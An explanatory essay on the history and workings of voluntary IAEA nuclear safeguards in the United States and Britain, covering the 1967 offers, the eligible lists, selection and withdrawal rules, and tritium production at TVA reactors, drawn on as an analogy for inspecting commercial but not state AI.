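# Voluntary nuclear inspections in nuclear-weapon states, and whether inspecting commercial but not state AI could work

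## Why states with nuclear weapons offered to be inspected

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have signed agreements that let IAEA inspectors into some of their civilian plants, though not their weapons sites. This arrangement is a precedent for considering whether an international agreement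 on artificial intelligence could inspect companies but not government projects.

### The treaty bargain

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, Article III of the treaty requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into a nuclear explosive. In return, Article IV recognises a right to develop civil nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. None of these articles requires a nuclear-weapon state to open its plants to inspection.

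Mark Hibbs notes in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) that for many years after the IAEA was founded in 1957, nobody seriously proposed safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states. This made sense, because safeguards exist to catch a state that is turning civilian uranium or plutonium into its first bomb. A state that already has bombs, and factories for making more, has little reason to take material from a power station.

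During the treaty talks, some governments wanted the nuclear powers to accept inspections too. According to the summary volume of a classified history compiled by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which led the American side of the negotiations, Sweden proposed an amendment that would have obliged the nuclear powers to bring their peaceful activities under safeguards step by step. India wanted international controls on every party. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the disarmament conference in Geneva, shelved the Swedish amendment and rejected India's proposal. The Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory, and American officials told their allies that insisting on such inspections would block any agreement on Article III. Any inspections in nuclear-weapon states would therefore have to be voluntary.

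### The complaint from industry

The states that were about to accept mandatory inspections worried about a commercial disadvantage. A. von Baeckmann, who advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988) that several industrialised countries believed inspections would add to their nuclear industries' costs and expose them to industrial espionage. Inspections might also compromise the confidentiality of their contracts. Their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face none of these problems.

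West Germany pressed the point hardest. In March 1967 William Foster, the director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went to Bonn to win support for the draft treaty. According to the agency's history, Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, raised the risk of espionage by inspectors. Ambassador Schnippenkoetter suggested that inspectors look only at the flow of fissionable material through a plant. The science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, asked whether machines could do the inspecting. Foster thought the idea had possibilities, and added that two men had needed only two days to inspect the Yankee reactor in the United States. In April, Vice President Hubert Humphrey told the German chancellor more bluntly that the fear was exaggerated, because most of what an inspector could learn was already in the open literature.

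European governments cared as much about who the inspectors would be as about what they would see. The Wilson Center's *Defence And Oversea Policy Committee* (1968) says that British diplomats sounded out governments in the European Economic Community and reported that they feared commercial espionage by inspectors from nuclear-weapon states. These governments also worried that the IAEA might displace Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already inspected civil nuclear material in its member states.

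Italy and Japan had similar concerns. The later part of the ACDA history, which the U.S. Department of State released in 2018, quotes Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, who warned that France might escape Euratom's controls and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. He also argued that the Italian constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. Japan's ambassador in Geneva said that Japanese industry disliked the existing IAEA rules and feared giving inspectors the right to inspect every facility, when checking the flow of material would be enough.

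West Germany's opposition was probably less about trade than its arguments suggested. Bonn had larger objections, above all that the treaty might rule out a future European nuclear force and that Washington was settling matters with Moscow without its allies. In April 1967 State Department intelligence thought it likely that the West German government had decided to kill the treaty if it could avoid the blame. At the end of the year ACDA concluded that its trouble with the allies came mainly from the articles banning the transfer and acquisition of weapons, not from the one on inspection. Canada is better evidence that the commercial complaint was sincere. It was broadly friendly to the treaty but also objected that competitors would go uninspected, and it indicated that it might be satisfied if the United States and Britain accepted IAEA safeguards too.

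### The offers of December 1967

ACDA had already proposed that remedy to the senior American officials responsible for arms control. On 21 February 1967 it suggested that the United States offer its own peaceful nuclear activities for inspection, to make Article III easier for others to accept. The leading members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy liked the idea. One of them, Senator John Pastore, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty without safeguards, so the administration could not simply drop Article III, which its allies disliked.

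American officials treated the offer as something to trade. In April ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, told the West Germans that the United States would not make it unless other countries accepted the safeguards the treaty required. A few days later Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote to Brandt that the United States would accept safeguards on all its peaceful activities if this helped to secure an effective Article III, and would announce the decision once a draft containing the article had been submitted in Geneva.

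On 23 March the Americans had asked Britain to join them. When the British asked what the offer would cover, Washington replied that it would hold back facilities only for military and security reasons, but then added that it would also exclude plants that enrich uranium (raise its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235), because opening them might spread the technology. The Americans made this exception to prevent proliferation, not to hide weapons work from inspectors. The Germans also feared that inspectors might carry knowledge away from their plants, but they were worried about losing sales. In early April the British representative told the NATO allies that London was considering the suggestion. British officials judged the gesture largely by its effect on Bonn, and a memorandum to the prime minister, which the Wilson Center has published, reported that the offer had impressed the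 Germans.

President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". A passage quoted in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement* (Carter, 1978) shows that Johnson meant to include both government and private activities, among them the fuel in electricity companies' reactors, the plants that made the fuel, and the chemical reprocessing of used fuel. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that more than 80 reactors would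 be open to inspection and that only six, all in military establishments, would stay closed.

Britain followed on 4 December, when Frederick Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the government would offer "similar safeguards" at home, with exclusions only for national security. The exchange in Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament, shows that the offer had little detail. When one member noted that Johnson had identified about 80 reactors and asked which British plants would be on the list, Mulley answered that this would have to come later. He thought it unlikely that France would make the same offer, and could give no assurance about the Soviet Union or China.

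Johnson spoke earlier than Rusk had foreseen in his letter. The allies were still arguing over three competing drafts of Article III, and Fisher hoped the speech would soften the German and Italian positions. Brandt praised the offer as an important move towards "equality and mutuality of controls", and the Italian president welcomed it at once. But four days after the speech, West Germany would accept only one of the drafts, with conditions, and Italy would support none. The article was agreed in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted the American wording.

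Both offers took effect only when safeguards applied in countries without nuclear weapons, which is one reason the agreements came so late. Britain's entered into force in 1978 and the United States' in 1980. France's followed in 1981 and the Soviet Union's in 1985, although neither country had joined in the promises of 1967.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with the state giving the IAEA design information for each plant, so that inspectors know where nuclear material enters, where it is kept, and how it could leave. The two sides then negotiate how often inspectors will visit and what they may see. The plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, and the state sends the IAEA an opening inventory and then reports each change.

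Material accountancy is a way to check those reports, much like a stock check in a warehouse. At a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium, for example, the opening stock of plutonium plus receipts minus shipments should equal the measured closing stock.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 120.0 |
| Receipts during the year | + 60.0 |
| Shipments during the year | − 55.0 |
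| Closing stock according to the books | 125.0 |
| Closing stock as measured | 124.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.6 kg does not prove theft, because instruments have errors and some powder always lodges in pipes and filters. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap and, if not, whether the missing amount would matter.

For the second judgment the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium of lower enrichment. The gap in the invented plant is therefore less than a tenth of a significant quantity. The problem is harder at larger plants. If measurement error came to 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through, a plant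 that handled 800 kg a year could lose 8 kg without anything looking clearly wrong in its books.

The speed of detection also matters, because a thief or a government needs time to turn material into a weapon. In states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month. It allows three months if the material has been in a reactor, because radioactivity makes it hard to handle and someone must first separate out the useful part. The goal is twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

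Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. After measuring a container, an inspector can put a tamper-indicating seal on it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid. Cameras cover places such as storage ponds, where moving a heavy fuel assembly takes equipment and is hard to hide. During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and check seals. They measure some items from outside with radiation detectors and send small samples of others to a laboratory. They may also wipe surfaces with cloths to check for traces of material that should not be there.

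All this shows whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete, with no undeclared plant elsewhere in the country. Checking completeness became urgent after 1991, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA now tries to check both in states without nuclear weapons. Completeness does not have the same meaning in a nuclear-weapon state, because the state is entitled to hold nuclear material that it never declares.

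### Three kinds of agreement

The IAEA applies these techniques under three kinds of legal agreement. The most common by far is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. It covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The U.S. Department of Energy counted 175 such agreements in early 2020.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They have item-specific agreements, which forbid any military use of the facilities, material or equipment they name. The agreements don't cover anything they don't name, such as a weapons plant.

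The nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, which read much like comprehensive agreements because the drafters worked from the same standard text. According to Von Baeckmann, the important differences are in what inspectors verify. Under a comprehensive agreement, they verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, whereas under a voluntary offer they verify only that material has not left civil use except in ways the agreement allows, which include withdrawal by the state.

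### List, select, verify, withdraw

A voluntary offer has four steps. First, the state lists the facilities it is willing to have inspected. The British and American agreements make everything civil eligible except what has direct national security significance, whereas France designates the material it will offer and the Soviet Union listed certain power stations and research reactors. In every case the state decides what is eligible, and the IAEA cannot add to the list.

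The IAEA then selects facilities from the list. It may choose only a few, or none under the American and Soviet agreements, which give it a right to inspect but no duty to do so. Selection was included because the IAEA could not afford to inspect everything. In March 1967 Foster told his Soviet counterpart that the agency had twelve inspectors. Planners recognised early that covering every civil plant in the nuclear-weapon states would cost far too much, and suggested spending between a fifth and a third of the effort that full coverage would take. According to von Baeckmann, the IAEA never reached even that level. In 1986 it inspected nine facilities in the four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements, and spent about 900 person-days there, against about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons. Hibbs reports that the IAEA calculated in the 1990s that safeguarding all civil nuclear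 activities in the five states would cost more than twice its entire annual safeguards budget.

The principles for choosing which facilities to inspect help show what the offers were for. The IAEA was to favour facilities of advanced design and those that were sensitive in international competition, because these were the plants whose foreign rivals had complained. It was also to rotate among similar plants, so that no company was inspected for long while similar plants went uninspected. In practice, a major part of the effort went to commitments that the nuclear-weapon states had already made under older agreements. The new agreements suspended the old ones on condition that an equivalent amount of material stayed under safeguards.

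This weakens the claim to equal treatment. A German fuel plant could count on being inspected, while an American one faced only a small chance of it because so few facilities were selected. Equal exposure to the rules has some value in principle, but it does not impose the same costs on two competitors.

The IAEA uses its ordinary methods of accountancy, seals, cameras and visits to verify material at the facilities it selects. The state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards at any time without anyone's consent, provided it notifies the IAEA beforehand. A state under a comprehensive agreement has no comparable freedom to move civil material into a weapons programme.

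### What the agreements say they are for

The preambles state the purpose. The British text says that the United Kingdom wished to encourage countries to join the NPT by showing that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage" through safeguards. The American preamble refers more generally to encouraging widespread adherence to the treaty, but Carter gave the Senate the same commercial explanation when he submitted the agreement in 1978. The French text refers to more states accepting safeguards, and the Soviet text adds the further development of safeguards techniques. Others had also noticed this practical benefit, since a modern plant in a nuclear-weapon state is a good place to train inspectors and try out instruments.

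None of the four gives limiting weapons as its purpose, and the agreements would be badly designed for it, since each government kept its weapons material outside them and could withdraw civil material. Von Baeckmann, who defended the offers, conceded that they made no direct contribution to non-proliferation and gave assurance about only a small fraction of the nuclear material in those states. He thought this could change if the nuclear powers agreed to reduce their arsenals, since inspectors could then verify that civil material had stopped flowing to the military. But that would require safeguards on all civil material in those states, which neither the eligible lists nor the IAEA's budget provided for.

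## The United States: a long list and few inspections

The United States signed its voluntary offer agreement on 18 November 1977. The Senate consented in July 1980, and the agreement entered into force that December. The IAEA published the text as INFCIRC/288, the name specialists still use. The preamble states the same commercial purpose as the British one. Under another clause of the preamble, the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than this purpose requires.

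The purpose and the limit on spending explain much of the record. Since 1980 the American government has kept more than 200 facilities open to selection, and the IAEA has chosen about twenty for inspection.

### Who decides what

Article 1(a) opens the country's nuclear facilities to safeguards, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The agreement defines nineteen terms, some as basic as "facility" and "enrichment", but not this phrase. The words "associated with" also make the exclusion slightly wider than the one in Johnson's speech, which covered only the activities themselves. An otherwise civilian plant could fall outside the agreement because of a single military contract.

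Article 1(b) requires the United States to give the IAEA a list of facilities that have no connection with the excluded activities, and allows it to add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The United States has sole authority to decide which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA has sole authority to choose among them, according to the history that accompanies the text in the State Department Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. Either side can take a dispute about the agreement's meaning to arbitration, but a tribunal would have little to judge about the list, since the test is what the United States considers appropriate.

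Article 2 gives the IAEA the right to apply safeguards at any facility on the list, and from time to time the IAEA tells the United States which facilities it has chosen. Under Article 2(c), the IAEA must take into account the American government's duty to treat similar commercial firms alike. Otherwise, one American company could make the same complaint about another that West Germany had made about American industry. The IAEA was therefore to rotate its inspections among similar plants.

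Under Article 3(c), inspectors must follow the same procedures they use at similar facilities in states without nuclear weapons. The bureau's history describes this as essential to the offer. If inspectors had been more lenient at an American fuel plant than at a Japanese one, they would have reinforced the complaint about unequal treatment that the inspections were meant to address.

Several other clauses protect the companies. The IAEA must guard commercial secrets, and the United States may turn down individual inspectors. It may also require inspectors to read sensitive design documents on American premises rather than take them away. During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points", where they can measure or watch the flow of nuclear material. Most of this comes from the standard text for states without nuclear weapons, so a German or Japanese company has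 much the same protection.

### Taking material or a plant back out

Under Article 12, the United States must notify the IAEA before it moves nuclear material from a selected facility to a domestic site that is not on the eligible list. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn. The agreement does not limit what the government does with the material afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a selected American store holds 500 kg of plutonium, and the government gives notice that it will withdraw 40 kg for weapons. That is five significant quantities, and withdrawing it for weapons would be a grave violation in a state without nuclear weapons. Here, the operator records the withdrawal as a domestic shipment "for a non-safeguarded activity", a category in the agreement, and the books now show 460 kg. If inspectors also measure 460 kg, the accounts balance and the United States has complied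 with the agreement. Inspectors would object only if material had left without notice. Article 28 accordingly gives the aim of the procedures as the timely detection of withdrawals "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement".

In its yearly findings for 2024, the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities of the five nuclear-weapon states had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards in a way that the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Because the conclusion covers both possibilities, readers cannot tell from it whether any state withdrew material.

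Article 34 covers the removal of whole facilities from the list. If the IAEA has selected a facility, the United States normally gives advance notice of the removal date and of the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. It may remove the facility without advance notice "in exceptional circumstances", but Article 34 gives no examples of these. If the IAEA has not selected the facility, the United States only has to give notice of its name and the removal date. Safeguards on the material end when the facility is removed from the list.

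Under the agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors could demand a remedy if it found that the United States had broken the rules. If none followed, the Board could report the matter under the IAEA's statute to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Such a case is unlikely, because the United States can lawfully withdraw plutonium from inspection by sending a letter and so has little reason to do it secretly.

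The agreement as a whole is harder to leave. It lasts as long as the United States remains in the NPT, but either side may end it on six months' notice if the two fail to agree on changes needed to keep it serving its original purpose.

### From licence to inspection

Most of the eligible facilities hold licences from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants. The Department of Energy, which runs the government's own nuclear sites, adds some of its facilities. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* describes how a new plant joins the list. When a company applies for a licence to build a plant, the NRC nominates it, and federal agencies assess whether it is connected with activities of direct national security significance. If they find no such connection, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress for review and, if Congress does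 not object, to the IAEA.

The United States made its offer voluntarily, but its companies cannot opt out. Every NRC-licensed facility goes on the list unless the government has given it a national security designation, and federal regulations require a company to cooperate if the IAEA selects its plant.

After a plant is selected, the company completes a questionnaire about the plant's layout and how nuclear material moves through it. The government has 45 days to submit this information to the IAEA, leaving out anything classified. Agencies decide case by case how to pass on the company's trade secrets. An opening inventory is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the plant was selected.

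If the IAEA wants to inspect the plant as well as receive its accounts, it proposes a plan like those it uses at comparable plants abroad. The plan may divide the plant into different accounting areas from those the NRC requires. The company also has to find office space for the inspectors and places for their equipment. Inspections begin under temporary arrangements while technicians install and test the instruments. The arrangements are later made permanent in a document specific to the plant, called the "facility attachment".

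The IAEA normally notifies the American government before each visit, and an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors. According to the NRC's FAQ *IAEA Safeguards*, the government may shield any activity, component or information it considers sensitive. The company must then make a reasonable effort to give inspectors the data they need in another way.

A selected company also has continuing duties, which the NRC described to the White House budget office in its *2022 Part 75 Final Supporting Statement*. The company must follow written accounting procedures, keep its accounting records for five years, and telephone the NRC immediately if more than a specified amount of nuclear material may have gone missing. The NRC estimated that the accounting took each selected plant 780 hours a year, or about $225,000 at the NRC's own staff rate of $288 an hour.

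This is a much smaller burden than European industry feared in 1967. However, the estimate leaves out the cost of hosting inspectors, because none of the plants concerned was under routine inspection. The NRC asked the four companies for comments on the requirements, but none replied.

### Accounts without routine inspection

Those four plants come under a second arrangement, the Reporting Protocol, which entered into force with the main agreement. It originated in the committee that advised the IAEA's board on safeguards agreements in 1970 and 1971. A group of governments led by Australia accepted that the IAEA could not fully inspect every eligible plant in the United States and Britain, but wanted all of them to carry some of the burden. The governments later considered having every unselected plant submit design information and accounts, but the IAEA feared that so many reports would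 overwhelm its staff. Under the compromise, the IAEA chooses a second group of plants, as many or as few as it likes, that report but are not routinely inspected.

A plant under the protocol supplies the same kind of information as an inspected one. It gives the IAEA a description of its design and an opening inventory, then reports every change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month. After each stocktaking, it sends a full material balance. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the United States its own book inventory for comparison.

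Inspectors may visit with at least a week's notice to check the design information, or for another purpose if both sides agree. The protocol gives them no right to make routine inspections and measure the material themselves. The operator therefore does all the counting, and the IAEA mainly checks whether the operator's figures are consistent. An operator who falsified the accounting records and the stocktaking in the same way could probably avoid detection.

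The reports are more useful for checking other countries. According to the NRC, they improve the IAEA's knowledge of nuclear material moving abroad. If an American plant ships fuel to a country under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can compare the quantity the American company reports sending with the quantity the customer reports receiving. Inspectors in the customer's country could then investigate any discrepancy.

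### What the IAEA has inspected

In early 1981 the IAEA selected two operating power reactors and one plant that made reactor fuel. In August it added a disused government research reactor that held plutonium, because the United States was already obliged to keep two kilograms of plutonium under safeguards. In 1982 it chose two more fuel plants under the Reporting Protocol. About every two years until 1988, the IAEA selected a different fuel plant and two different power reactors for inspection and dropped the previous ones.

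The IAEA applied this rotation very unevenly across the industry. By the end of 1984, it had selected for inspection or reporting every commercial plant in the United States that made fuel for power reactors, but it inspected only a handful of the power reactors themselves. This fits the purpose of the offer, since fuel companies, unlike American power stations, compete for customers abroad.

The Portsmouth centrifuge plant in Ohio was the most ambitious case. In 1967 Washington intended to keep enrichment plants out of its offer for fear of spreading the technology, but in July 1983 it put this one on the eligible list. The IAEA selected it the next month. Its inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. In June 1985 the Department of Energy cancelled the project. The government took the plant off the list after the nuclear material left the site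 in July, which is how Article 34 is ordinarily used.

The government's list has remained long. The NRC part, published as *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), has 249 entries. It shows four that the IAEA has currently selected, all for reporting only.

| Type of facility | Entries on the 2018 list | Selected for reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 | 0 |
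| Power reactors unfinished or not started | 12 | 0 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 | 0 |
| Uranium conversion plants | 3 | 0 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 4 | 3 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 | 1 |
| Separate stores for spent fuel | 75 | 0 |
| Other | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 249 | 4 |

The total makes the offer look larger than it is. One entry is a five-watt teaching reactor at Idaho State University. The list also includes two unfinished reactors at Bellefonte in Alabama, which have had construction permits since 1974 but which nobody was building. Nearly a third of the entries are spent-fuel stores, either under water or in casks. These places hold nuclear material, or might one day, but inspecting them would provide little evidence about whether safeguards handicap an industry. The four plants that the IAEA has selected are the only three on the list still making fuel and the only enrichment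 plant. For reporting, the IAEA has therefore covered the part of the industry that matters most in international trade.

Official figures for past inspections differ slightly. One NRC page lists thirteen licensed facilities that the IAEA selected and inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium. Other NRC pages, including *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, give the number since 1980 as twelve. The NRC does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the higher figure includes projects as well as plants. The total would be twelve if one dilution project took place at a plant already counted, or if the two projects were counted as one. Either way, the IAEA has inspected about one in twenty of the licensed facilities open to it.

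The figure of about twenty for the whole country also includes government sites without an NRC licence. By December 2020 the only US facility still receiving inspections was one of these sites, a plutonium store at the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Hanks's *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations* lists it as the only facility selected under the main agreement. The other four facilities it lists are under the Reporting Protocol: the Framatome fuel plant in Washington state, the Westinghouse plant in South Carolina, the Global Nuclear Fuel plant in North Carolina, and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. The IAEA has not selected any NRC-licensed facility for inspection since 2010.

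Little has changed since then. In 2022 the NRC counted 244 eligible licensees, of which the IAEA had selected four, and expected one more selection within three years. A similar, undated NRC statement counts 256, again with four selected and one more expected within three years. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, puts the yearly paperwork under these rules at 4,026 hours, up from 3,234 in 2022. The increase of 792 hours is exactly what the NRC allowed in 2022 for one selected plant, so the new total probably includes the fifth selection it was already expecting then.

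No American company is known to be under routine IAEA inspection. The claim that American companies accept the same burden as their foreign competitors now depends on their eligibility for inspection and on the nuclear material accounts that four of them send to the IAEA.

### Tritium for warheads from power reactors

The eligible list is supposed to exclude facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance, but it includes a power station that makes tritium for nuclear warheads.

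Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive yield of a thermonuclear weapon. About 5.5 per cent of any stock decays each year, so a country that wants to keep such weapons working has to replace it. The United States stopped making tritium in 1988 because of operational and safety problems at Savannah River, and for years reused tritium from dismantled warheads. Senor of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory recounts that officials first considered reactors built specially for the purpose, and later compared commercial power reactors with particle accelerators. In December 1998 the energy secretary chose power reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company.

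The reactor produces tritium while it generates electricity. A pressurised-water reactor normally contains some boron rods, which absorb surplus neutrons. According to an NRC fact sheet, the Department of Energy's rods contain lithium instead. When a lithium atom absorbs a neutron, it splits into helium and tritium. After a fuel cycle of about 18 months, TVA removes the rods and sends them to Savannah River, where the Department of Energy extracts the tritium for the weapons programme.

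TVA tested a few rods at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in 1997. The NRC licensed production at Watts Bar and at TVA's nearby Sequoyah plant in 2002, and production began at Watts Bar in 2003. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, decided in *Production of Tritium in Commercial Light Water Reactors* (2016) that TVA could irradiate up to 5,000 rods every 18 months across the two sites. NNSA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2023) and TVA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024) dealt with raising the number at Watts Bar. According to SRS Watch, a group that campaigns on the Savannah River Site, the NRC published a notice in February 2024 in favour of raising the limit for each of the two Watts Bar reactors from 1,792 rods per cycle to 2,496. The two reactors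 could then irradiate 4,992 rods per cycle, almost as many as the 2016 decision allowed across both sites.

The 2018 eligible list includes both Watts Bar reactors and both Sequoyah reactors. It also includes the Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina, "excluding areas associated with the TPBAR project". TPBAR stands for tritium-producing burnable absorber rod. The government has therefore excluded the part of the factory connected with the rods from inspection, but not the reactors that turn the rods' lithium into tritium.

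This is hard to reconcile with Article 1(b), under which a facility's eligibility depends on what it is associated with. The electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also excludes facilities of direct national security significance from the list. In its 2016 decision, the NNSA said that "national security requirements" would help determine how many rods went into each cycle. The list includes no explanation. One possible reason is that the agreement covers only "nuclear material", which includes uranium, plutonium and thorium but not tritium or lithium. The uranium fuel at Watts Bar produces electricity as it would anywhere else, and officials may regard that as the relevant activity. They probably closed part of the Westinghouse plant to inspectors to avoid revealing how the rods work.

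If so, the government has used the exclusion to protect sensitive information rather than to separate civilian from military work. Under an AI agreement with the same clause, a commercial data centre could also run military models and stay on the list, with only certain rooms closed to inspectors.

According to the Arms Control Association (2003), a research and advocacy group in Washington, the Department of Energy defended the use of commercial power reactors because it judged that they would be more flexible. Critics replied that the programme blurred the line between civilian and military technology and damaged the credibility of American non-proliferation policy. Kucia (2002) wrote that the licences broke a taboo. At the time of the first test, Physics World (1997) reported that the United States was giving up a separation between civilian and military uses that it had maintained for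 half a century. A later article from the Arms Control Association traced that separation to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and said critics mainly feared that other countries would feel freer to use their own power reactors for weapons.

The NPT does not forbid a nuclear-weapon state to make tritium in a power station, so critics object to the example the United States sets. It is hard to establish whether any government has followed that example. Because TVA is publicly owned, the mixing of civilian and military work is less stark than it would be at a private utility, although the eligible list does not distinguish TVA's reactors from those of other utilities.

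The IAEA could select Watts Bar for inspection at any time. Its inspectors would count the fuel assemblies and check the uranium and plutonium accounts, which would not include the tritium. If they came too close to the rods that produce the tritium, the government could shield the rods from view or take the reactors off the list.

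## The United Kingdom: hundreds of withdrawals, then published limits

Britain's voluntary offer agreement, the first by any nuclear-weapon state, took effect on 14 August 1978, more than two years before the American one. By July 1998 the British government had given notice 591 times that it was taking nuclear material out of safeguards. It announced that month that it would in future withdraw only small quantities unsuitable for explosives, and would publish the details. Britain kept the legal right to withdraw more after that announcement, and still has it after leaving Euratom.

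### Two sets of inspectors

The 1978 agreement was between Britain, the IAEA and Euratom, and only the IAEA's share of the work was voluntary. According to Sudakovova's *BREXATOM* (2019), Euratom had applied safeguards at all British civilian facilities since the country joined the European Communities in 1973. The Euratom Treaty makes these inspections compulsory for every member, with or without nuclear weapons, but exempts material that a state is processing for defence, or has processed for defence and keeps in a military establishment.

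The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) explains how the two organisations planned to divide that work. Joint teams would inspect plants that enriched uranium, reprocessed used fuel or handled significant amounts of plutonium. Team members would share working papers and, where possible, attach a single seal for both organisations. Each organisation would receive a full copy of the data and draw its own conclusion.

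In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, inspecting a plant that reprocesses fuel containing 1,000 kg of plutonium a year would take an estimated 670 days of Euratom inspectors' time and 630 days of the IAEA's. In 1986 the IAEA spent about 900 person-days in all the nuclear-weapon states, so one such plant would have taken up most of that time. The IAEA could avoid this work by not selecting the plant.

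The Commission called Britain's list of facilities and the IAEA's selection from it "unilateral acts", since neither side needed the other's consent.

Article 14 allowed Britain to withdraw material for national security reasons if it notified both organisations in advance. Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons that the notice period was normally ten days (Hansard, 1989).

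### What ministers told Parliament

Much of what the public learned about the withdrawals came from MPs' persistent questions. In July 1985 Paddy Ashdown asked whether the government had used Article 14 to withdraw plutonium for defence purposes. Alastair Goodlad, another energy minister, replied that it had withdrawn plutonium, but that the material "did not come from civil reactors" (Hansard, 1985). Ashdown also wanted the government to tell Parliament whenever this happened. Goodlad answered only that the government informed Euratom and the IAEA.

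The next summer Goodlad gave more detail. Hansard (1986) records that, when asked about plutonium, he said there had been 53 notices, and that in July he told Parliament there had been 50 temporary withdrawals of up to 12 grams each. He also referred to three permanent withdrawals, which account for the remaining notices.

Ministers then stopped giving figures. Paul Flynn asked how many withdrawals there had been since May 1979. Spicer replied in June 1989 that some had been temporary, with the material returning after processing in plants outside safeguards, and others permanent. He said that revealing details of the permanent ones would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1989). In May, Tony Benn, who had been energy secretary when the agreement took effect, had asked the government to negotiate the deletion of Article 14, and the government answered only "No" (Hansard, 1989).

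In May 1990 Harry Barnes asked for yearly numbers, the materials involved and the purpose of each withdrawal. Tony Baldry, now answering for the energy department, said in Hansard (1990) that Euratom and the IAEA received such details "on a strictly confidential basis". In June Ken Livingstone asked about the quantity and isotopic composition of the plutonium permanently withdrawn, and Baldry referred him to the same answer. The government chose to keep these details confidential. The agreement restricts what the IAEA may publish about Britain, but Britain could release its own notices, and later did.

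The government gave figures again in December 1993, when Tim Eggar, a trade and industry minister, told Llew Smith, a Labour MP who pursued the subject for years, that there had been 46 withdrawal notices since the start of 1990. In January 1994 Eggar gave the full count since May 1979, which was 571. By July 1998 the total was 591, according to Hansard (1998), which suggests about 20 more in four and a half years.

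| Period | Notices | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1979 to December 1989 | about 525 | about 49 |
| January 1990 to January 1994 | about 46 | about 12 |
| January 1994 to July 1998 | about 20 | about 4 |

Withdrawals had therefore become much rarer before the government promised to limit them. But the number of notices alone doesn't measure how much material was withdrawn, because a notice might cover a few grams for a laboratory or a large consignment.

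Eggar and his successor John Battle described "the majority" of the withdrawals in similar terms. In some cases, material went to a Ministry of Defence site for processing and then returned to safeguards. In others, it left safeguards permanently but was of little military interest, such as depleted uranium for radiation shielding or small samples for research. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235.

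"The majority" of 591 could be as few as 296. Smith had asked Battle how many withdrawals were permanent, and for the quantities, types and purposes in each case. The answer contained none of these figures.

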